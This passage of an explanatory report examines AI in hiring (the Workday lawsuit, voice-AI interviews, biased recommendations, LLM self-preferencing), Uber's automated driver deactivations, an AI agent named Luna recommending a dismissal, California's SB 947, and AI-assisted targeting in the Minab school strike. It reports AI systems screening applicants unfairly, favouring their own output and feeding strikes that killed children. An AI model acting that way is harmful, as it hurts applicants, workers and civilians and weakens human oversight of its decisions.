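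This was a preliminary step with a low bar. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the court looks more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence, when the defendant usually asks it to break up the collective.

Workday had warned that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that if the alleged discrimination was widespread, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The figure covers older applicants at every employer on the platform, including those whose employers never switched on the disputed features or whose recruiters read every application themselves, so it doesn't show how many people the AI rejected. Workday gives no count of rejections by its software in its latest filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, or about one in 6,700 if 100 million were eligible.

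### What a string of rejections can prove

A hundred rejections in a row are stronger evidence of a faulty filter if suitable applicants usually succeed more often. If each application has a 5 percent chance of passing the first screening, and the results are independent, only about one suitable person in 170 would fail 100 times by chance. If the chance is 2 percent, about one in eight would. But the results may not be independent. Mobley could be rejected everywhere because the same filter misjudges him each time, or because his CV is weak. Workday points out that he testified to leaving relevant experience off his CV for some of the jobs.

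One of Workday's arguments has a similar weakness. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Suppose the features cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4 to 2 percent. Out of 100 applications, 98 would then fail at employers with the features and 96 at the others. Few applicants would notice that the features had halved their interviews.

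Settling the question would require the ages and results of many applicants, including younger ones. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to prove the disparity. Workday also says that it tests its products rigorously for bias, but the applicants cannot check this because, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test data.

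### The case at the end of 2026

Workday also argued that California's discrimination law should not protect people who live and apply for work elsewhere. That summer Lin let most of those claims proceed because the plaintiffs allege that the company designed, trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age law.

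In September the applicants asked for class status for their claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that they argued the cost and complexity of the case would make individual lawsuits unrealistic. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. If Lin agrees to break up the collective, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few people, however, would pay for an expert analysis of hiring software to contest a single rejection. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

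### A machine that asks the questions

Software can also be useful later in the process, by gathering information for a recruiter to judge. The best evidence comes from a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, which it was filling for large American and European companies. The experiment randomly assigned eligible applicants to speak to a human recruiter, speak to an AI voice agent called Anna, or choose between them. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human recruiter or to Anna.

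Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which set the topics and their order but left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person, although the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month.

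Leniency toward people the recruiters had not met does not seem to explain the extra hires. Recruiters did give higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by the AI, mostly by moving low scores up to medium ones. But if they had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been worse on average and more likely to drop out. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the revised version of the paper, also reports that the people hired were no less productive.

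The transcripts suggest this may be because the AI covered the required topics somewhat more reliably and drew out more of the kind of conversation that predicts an offer in interviews led by people. Of the AI's interviews, 42 percent counted as comprehensive, compared with 39 percent of the recruiters'. A tired recruiter may skip a question, and the applicant then loses the chance to answer it.

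When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked an AI interviewer over a human. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* suggests convenience as a possible reason, since they could book an AI interview sooner. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, so some may have hoped that a machine would be easier to face. Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, though they found the AI less natural. After an AI interview, 3.3 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent after a human one. But 5 percent of the people assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7 percent of the AI interviews had technical problems.

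The finding may not carry over to other kinds of hiring. This firm made an offer to everyone it judged good enough, so hiring one applicant did not have to mean rejecting another. When 200 people compete for one post, better interviews can only change who gets it. A month is also a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the partner firm's chief AI economist after the study ended. The firm had no part in the analysis, and he and Henkel had registered their plan in advance, which limits how much any sympathy for the firm could have shaped the results.

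### A machine that says whom to choose

PSG's recruiters received a conversation but no advice on how to interpret it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested what happens when people receive biased advice from software. In their 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 online participants made 1,526 usable decisions about 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

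In each round a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and student societies to signal this. The researchers had checked beforehand that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to favour one group by picking two candidates from it and one from the other. Participants did the first round alone and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI. The table gives the results for the better-paid occupations.

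| Recommendations | Share that favoured white candidates | Chance that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants treated the groups alike. When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its bias almost exactly, and they resisted a little only when the bias was extreme. The pattern was similar for the low-paid jobs. Even participants who said afterwards that the recommendations were poor had often followed them.

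Wilson and colleagues also report that people selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype 13 percent more often if they first took a test of unconscious bias. That result is less certain because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

The 90 percent figure describes choices between equally good candidates, and it probably overstates how much a recommendation sways people when one candidate is clearly better. The four suitable CVs were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The participants were also paid volunteers making imaginary hires. In 15 percent of all rounds they picked the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and Wilson and colleagues had to discard those rounds. Recommendations changed the decisions of the Dane County judge, who decided real cases and could question the defendant,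 far less. But recruiters who screen hundreds of CVs at about a minute each are probably more like the volunteers than the judge, and a long list of applicants includes many who are almost equally good.

Participants could not have avoided the problem by being more careful either. A participant who sees the AI recommend two good white candidates has no reason to object, because both deserve an interview. The bias appears only over many decisions, so someone making just one cannot see it.

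### Gathering information and giving advice

The results of the two experiments are compatible. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, PSG's software raised E, the superior's chance of knowing the facts. A recommendation raises e, the subordinate's chance, or at least appears to, which gives the recruiter a reason to look less closely herself. A company could sell both functions in one product, and they would have opposite effects on its customers' control.

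The line between conducting an interview and judging the applicant is not always clear. An interviewer chooses what to follow up, and the recruiter can't weigh an answer that nobody asked for. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent conversation can still include irrelevant questions or reward a way of talking unrelated to the job. PSG's recruiters seem to have been somewhat cautious, since they gave less weight to interviews the AI had conducted and more to the language test. They also took about twice as long to review those interviews, eWeek reports. A firm that had bought the system to save time might object to that. The obvious way to speed up reviews would be a summary with a score at the top, which would give the recruiter a recommendation again.

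Companies already sell AI voice interviews widely. The supplier Fireflies reports that its agents have held more than 40,000 conversations of various kinds for 2,100 organisations (The Next Web, *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls*). Since August 2026, employers in the European Union have had to tell candidates when they are talking to a machine, but the stricter duties for high-risk recruitment software won't apply until December 2027. Thomas Ioele, who runs the staffing firm TalentBridge, says in *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring* (Mills, 2026) that candidates should also know what the software evaluates, how much weight its output carries and whether a person reviews it. His firm uses an AI recruiter for first screenings, so he has an interest in people trusting such tools, but an applicant would need all of this information to know whom to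 ask for a second look.

Steering recruiters can also do good. In a 2004 study, CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more replies than the same CVs with Black-sounding names. If recruiters follow a balanced recommendation as readily as a biased one, a fair tool could correct some of that prejudice. The employer would still be relying on the vendor's idea of fairness, and would need figures on who passes the screening to know whether the tool works as promised.

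### One filter for many employers

A recruiter with odd tastes does limited damage, because applicants can try another employer with a different recruiter. That protection weakens if many employers buy the same filter. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's filter wrongly rejects 10 percent of them.

| | Ten independent filters | The same filter ten times |
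|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| People with no wrongful rejection | About 350 | 900 |
| People whom all ten wrongly reject | Almost certainly none | 100 |

Each employer loses about 100 good applicants whether the filters are independent or shared, so no employer would notice a difference. Most applicants would do better under the shared filter. But with independent filters nearly everyone still has several employers to choose from, while under the shared filter 100 people can't get past the first screening anywhere and may conclude that they are unemployable.

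Real labour markets lie somewhere between the two columns. Human recruiters share prejudices, as the study of names shows, so their errors were never fully independent. Employers who buy the same software don't necessarily run the same filter either. Workday says that two companies built its three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, fewer than one in five had enabled any of them. How similar the employers' filters are will be one issue at the hearing in March. The more alike they are, the stronger the case for hearing the applicants' claims together, so Workday's best defence is that there is no single filter.

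Competition could fix the problem, but only if a firm with a different filter noticed the good people whom everyone else rejects and hired them. Most of the employers in the Harvard and Accenture study believed that their criteria screened out qualified candidates, yet they had evidently not stopped using those criteria.

When many employers screen applicants with the same AI model, they also favour people who know how it works. In simulations in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a language model read ten summaries of CVs and shortlisted four. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 each favoured candidates who had used it to write their CV over those who had written their own. An applicant could gain little by guessing which model would read her CV if employers used a variety of them, but if most used the same one, she could use it to write her CV, and a better-qualified applicant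 who wrote his own would lose out at one employer after another.

A rejected applicant would have trouble finding out why. An employee facing dismissal knows who employs him and can usually ask for a reason, but an applicant gets a standard email and can't tell whether ten refusals came from ten recruiters or one piece of software. Lawsuits over such software are still rare, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* think one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers use it.

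## Dismissing workers by algorithm

The ride-hailing company Uber accused four drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which shut them out of the app that supplied their work. The drivers went to court in the Netherlands to find out why. They said that software had made the decision, while Uber said that its employees had.

### From fraud signal to closed account

Uber's software searches for behaviour that suggests cheating. In a later case, the signals included taking unnecessary detours that inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Both signals depend on the driver's intent, which trip data doesn't record. A long route may be an attempt to overcharge or a way around a closed road. If few drivers cheat, even accurate software can flag more honest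 drivers than dishonest ones.

Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that a flag only starts an investigation. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq's summary of Uber's position, a specialised team then looks into the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, and Uber closes the account only if two team members agree.

Uber then sent each driver a message. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four messages accused the driver of fraud without saying what he had done. Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts, so a driver with an innocent explanation for a detour had nobody to give it to.

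In March 2021 the District Court accepted Uber's account and ruled that people had made the final decision, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports. A month later an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers whom it had accused of fraud. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that this was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not appear. The judgment is weak evidence about Uber's reviewers because nobody was there to defend them.

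### Why the Court of Appeal called the review symbolic

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding about human involvement. It held that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). The decisions therefore counted as "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though employees took part.

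Uber had described a procedure but had little evidence of what it achieved. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there had been no personal contact with the drivers, and Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers it had heard before permanently deactivating them. Such evidence would have helped to show that the reviewers sometimes learned something the software had missed.

The rule that two employees must agree protects drivers only if the two can reach different conclusions. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 percent of the flags against honest drivers. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9 percent. But reviewers who read the same trip record and follow the same protocol will tend to make the same errors, so the figure could stay close to 30 percent. Talking to the driver could improve accuracy more than adding a second reviewer.

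The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the information they had requested about the decisions, but it did not settle whether any of them had cheated. According to Personnel Today, Uber had argued that it needed to protect trade secrets, that "very specific circumstances" had triggered the flags, and that human teams had reviewed them. The court held that trade secrets do not justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records.

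In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, who had won the right to an explanation. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge also questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests. The union had helped to bring the case, so its summary may be slanted, but Eurofound gives the same amounts.

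### The fine of August 2026

A separate complaint, which a French human rights group filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, worked on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

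Uber says it will appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one of the two kinds of decision, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost work in total.

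The four drivers in the Court of Appeal case were permanently deactivated for fraud, while the regulator's finding about fraud concerns temporary deactivations, so the fine does not show that the court was right about them. But the finding extends the principle to short interruptions, on the ground that a blocked driver earns nothing. The regulator's deputy chair said of the blocked drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

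Drivers can lose income even while their accounts stay open. In a collective claim published in 2026 on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, a drivers' organisation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. A driver who gets fewer or worse trips may never receive a decision to contest.

### The AI store manager in San Francisco

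Uber said that people had made a decision that the court attributed to software. A company in the United States has announced that an AI fired someone, although people did much of the deciding.

In 2026 Andon Labs, a research start-up, gave a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access to Luna, an AI agent (a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages or buying goods). Luna's task was to open a shop, choose what to sell and hire staff. In August it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

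In a 14 August blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon called the firing "Luna's decision" and said it was, as far as the company knows, the first time an AI boss has fired a human. Andon also conceded that "we had to remind her to act". Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* gives a fuller sequence of events, based on reports of the shop's internal logs.

| Step | Who took it |
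|---|---|
| Write an attendance policy | Luna |
| Issue warnings and extra training over several months | Luna |
| Prompt a search for the policy and a review of the records | Andon's staff |
| Propose a formal warning | Luna |
| Describe earlier conversations with the employee and ask whether the employee was still a good fit | A human manager |
| Propose dismissal | Luna |
| Review the proposal and dismiss the employee | Andon's staff |

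Luna proposed dismissal only after the manager added information that was not in its records. The manager's question may also have suggested the answer, since people seldom ask whether someone is "still a good fit" when they are happy with that person. Andon wrote on X that most models would have done the same, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't show how much of the decision came from the model and how much from the manager. A better test would run the same conversation many times, with and without the manager's remarks, and count how often the model proposes dismissal.

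Andon always had formal authority, because it employs the shop's workers. Fortune (2026) reports that when Andon opened the shop, it promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", although it added "for now". It also seems to have kept most of the real authority. Its staff decided when to raise the matter, supplied information before the recommendation changed, and could have stopped at the formal warning.

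Both companies had reasons to describe their procedures as they did. Uber had to show that people were involved to comply with the law. Andon gets attention if a machine fires someone, and Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing (*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, 2026). In both cases, records of who did what are better evidence of how the decision was made than the company's description of it.

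Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, defended the dismissal by saying that a human would have fired the employee much earlier. He is probably right, given the 17 late arrivals. But Luna had lost track of its own policy, so the employee got months of leniency by accident. Someone who receives repeated warnings without consequences might reasonably conclude that the employer tolerates lateness.

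### The employers' case and the workers' case

Employers can argue that software treats people alike. A manager may excuse a friend's lateness and punish the same lateness in someone he dislikes, while a program that counts late shifts counts them the same way for everyone. This argument favours simple rules more than language models, because a language model can fail to apply an attendance policy that a spreadsheet would apply consistently.

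A system with no personal favourites can still produce unfair results. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* mentions complaints by Meta employees that the company's AI tools disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave for layoffs. These are allegations, but such a result could easily arise without hostility. If a tool ranks people by their output over a year, someone who was ill for three months will look a quarter less productive than an equally good colleague.

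The employers' argument about speed is harder to answer. If a driver is overcharging passengers, every day of investigation costs somebody money. Let q be the chance that a fraud flag is right, F the daily loss from letting real fraud continue, and D the daily income that an honest driver loses while suspended. Suspending the driver until somebody has investigated does less harm on average than letting him work if

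qF > (1 − q)D.

With F at $50 and D at $150, the company should suspend the driver before investigating only if q is above 75 percent. But the company and its passengers bear F, while the driver bears most of D, so a company that considers only its own losses would suspend drivers on much weaker evidence. The law can correct this by making unjustified suspensions expensive or by requiring a person to look at the evidence first. A quick human check before the suspension and a full hearing soon afterwards would preserve much of the speed of automated suspension.

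Workers want to know the reason for a dismissal because they can't answer an accusation without it. Employers may worry that detailed reasons teach cheats to avoid detection, but Uber could tell a driver which trips looked suspicious without publishing the formula that selected them. The driver could then explain that he took a detour because a road was closed. Some drivers will lie, but a reviewer can check whether the road was closed.

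A hearing also gives the reviewer information that is not in the file. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it raises the superior's chance of knowing the facts, while rereading the software's data may barely raise it. But at 20 minutes a call, hearing 1,000 flagged drivers would take one employee about 333 hours, or roughly two months of work. That seems modest when drivers may permanently lose their work, but harder to justify for an hour-long suspension.

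Finally, workers want someone who can make an exception, as a judge might for the tenant who missed her appeal deadline because she was in hospital. A manager who knows why an employee keeps arriving late could move his shifts, but only if the employer lets her depart from the rule. Allowing exceptions also makes favouritism possible again, so the disagreement between employers and workers is partly about how far to trust managers.

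### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has chosen a middle course with Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text.

The Act covers any "automated decision system", which it defines as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. The definition excludes tools such as spam filters, calculators and databases, but it includes attendance trackers and customer-rating systems, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90 percent of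 American managers said they had at least one algorithmic management tool.

An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, or interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

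The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name someone the employee can contact. If the employee asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used.

Employers and unions can opt out of the Act through a collective agreement that explicitly waives it and includes its own protections against algorithmic management. The Act also does not apply where federal law or a federal contract on aircraft development, national security, defence or space requires the system or makes it reasonably necessary. It covers only employees, not independent contractors.

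SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, went much further. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and in most cases required notice before an employer used a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It also defined "worker" to include independent contractors. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even the most innocuous tools.

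Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the narrower SB 947 in February 2026. The bill still covered deactivations in June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Lawmakers later removed deactivations and changed "worker" to "employee". They also dropped workers' own right to sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

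### Would a reviewer who approves every flag satisfy the Act?

Whether the employer complies with the Act depends on what the reviewer does before she approves. If she clicks through the flags without opening the files, she has not corroborated anything "using data", and her employer would break the law. Her employer probably complies if she opens each file, sees the detour that the software flagged and agrees that it looks like fraud. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and does not require her to be trained or to speak to the employee. It explicitly allows her to use the data that produced the output as corroboration.

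That is a weak test for fraud, because the data can confirm that the detour happened without showing why, which is usually the question. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, gave weight to whether Uber had heard any drivers. A Californian court could read "corroborate" as requiring independent support, as it often does in everyday use, but the reference to the system's own data counts against that reading.

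A perfect approval record would not prove a violation either, since all the flags might be right. But once somebody has shown that the employer used a system for a covered decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. This should encourage employers to record what reviewers looked at, which is the kind of evidence Uber lacked. However, this clause still reflects the earlier drafts, because it applies where a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and does not mention termination. Courts will probably include dismissals, given the purpose of the Act, but an employer could argue otherwise.

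The Act does not define "primarily", so employers can also try to avoid the requirement by denying that they relied primarily on the system. An employer with Uber's procedure could say that the flag only opened an investigation and that two employees then decided. In that case it would need neither corroboration nor a notice.

| | Uber's drivers | Andon's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Would the Act apply? | Not to independent contractors | Yes, if the dismissal took place after June 2027 |
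| Did the employer rely primarily on software? | The Court of Appeal thought the human part was symbolic | Andon says Luna decided, but staff steered it |
| Could the review count as corroboration? | Probably, if reviewers examined the trip records | Probably, from the attendance records and the manager's knowledge |

So the Act would not cover drivers who work as contractors, although cases like theirs show most clearly what can go wrong. It would cover Andon's employee, but would probably have changed little beyond requiring Andon to send a notice. Andon could hardly have denied relying on an AI, since it had announced that one had fired someone.

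Corroboration could also be circular in Andon's case. The manager's opinion of the employee went into Luna's recommendation. If the same manager then reviewed the recommendation, she could corroborate it with that opinion, which the Act allows as a supervisory evaluation. The employee would learn from the notice that a person had corroborated the output, but not that the same person had helped produce it.

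The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120. An employer who considered only that penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of having to pay was below 24 percent. Punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which the Act also mentions, could make skipping it more expensive. At $500 each, violations against all 126 drivers in Uber's figure for 2021 would have cost the company $63,000 in civil penalties.

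## Choosing targets in war: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States and Israel had launched their war against Iran that day. American military records described the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Staff had prepared the day's targets with Maven, a system that uses AI to process intelligence, and people had approved the strikes.

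The people who approve a missile strike have to find any mistake beforehand, because a strike, unlike the wrongful suspension of an Uber driver's account, cannot be reversed.

Most of what is publicly known about how the Minab school was overlooked comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon investigation. The fullest account, from September, appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

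### The death toll

Sources give different death tolls, and several early counts were higher than later ones. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported at least 175 dead. In late March the UN's human rights chief, Türk (2026), cited "a reported 168" in *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*. In early April Minab's general prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reported in September that more than 150 people had died, including at least 123 children.

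Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the prosecutor's figure. But The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* describes the 22 people at Lamerd as killed or injured, so the mission's count for Minab may not match the prosecutor's exactly. The prosecutor works for a government at war with the United States, but his total is lower than most early counts and close to Bloomberg's.

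### Evidence and anonymous accounts

The United States has not accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that an independent weapons inspector examined pictures of missile fragments from the site and thought the fragments came from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have.

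Some parts of the story rest on physical evidence that outsiders can check, and others only on what officials told reporters.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school had operated openly for years | Satellite images, the school's website and social media posts |
| American missiles hit it | Missile fragments, the UN mission and accounts of the Pentagon's own inquiry |
| The missiles were on target | The UN mission's findings |
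| The main database still listed an IRGC facility | Unnamed officials, in several news reports |
| An analyst had noted the changes in 2019 | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |

The unnamed officials were close to the investigation, and their accounts are consistent with each other. But they chose what to reveal, and some may want to blame the software or the staff cuts instead of colleagues who approved the strike.

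The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that missed the nearby IRGC base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentional targeting of a school building. That description could mislead readers, because an attacker can aim at a building on purpose while believing it is a naval base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times, the mission held that the failure to verify the target was reckless, not merely negligent, because the US knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian.

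"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the findings are not binding. The US State Department said it gives them no credibility. The mission says the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while Bloomberg's sources describe an old classification that nobody corrected. Both could be true, since a report that a commander was there would have seemed more believable if the site was already listed as a base.

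The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. Cooper ordered the investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general submitted the report in April, and Centcom was still reviewing it in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon also delayed a related review of the intelligence. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials planned to withhold the results until after the 3 November elections, although officials said the work had been nearly complete for months. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. The report appears to have remained unpublished in November.

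### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stands on land that once belonged to an IRGC compound, less than 100 yards from a naval installation. According to Military Times, Amnesty International found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school seems to have had its own entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

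In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the Pentagon's official target database, so the remark never reached a commander. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

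MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "long-standing deficiencies" in the database. A more automated replacement is years late, and Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authority. American forces also use MIDB for their no-strike lists, which record places they must not attack. A planner who checked the school against such a list might therefore have relied on the same outdated information that made it a target.

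Old satellite images may also have contributed. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used images that were seven years old, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that these did not show the school. But seven years earlier, in about 2019, commercial images already showed its walls and playground. Either the military's images were older or poorer than the report suggests, or somebody looked at the school and did not recognise it. Newer images would have helped in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

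Keeping such records current is a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the most important ones alone took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The US evidently had outdated records long before it had Maven.

### What Maven did

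Palantir, an American data company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. The system combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. According to Military Times, it classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and puts together strike plans. Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also reports, citing senior US officials, that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

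The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Accounts differ on how many came from the software. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, writes that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Neither number shows how many suggestions people rejected.

Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and work out how each one served the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The New Indian Express reports that the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 sites. The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list because it could disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The school went into Maven under its old classification, along with other sites, and came out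 among the recommended targets for the first day.

People had recorded the school as a naval base, and Maven passed that record on. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software itself mistook the school for a base. Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Even perfect recognition would not have helped if nobody had asked Maven to compare the building with its record. The figures are also two years old, so they are weak evidence about the system the US used in Iran.

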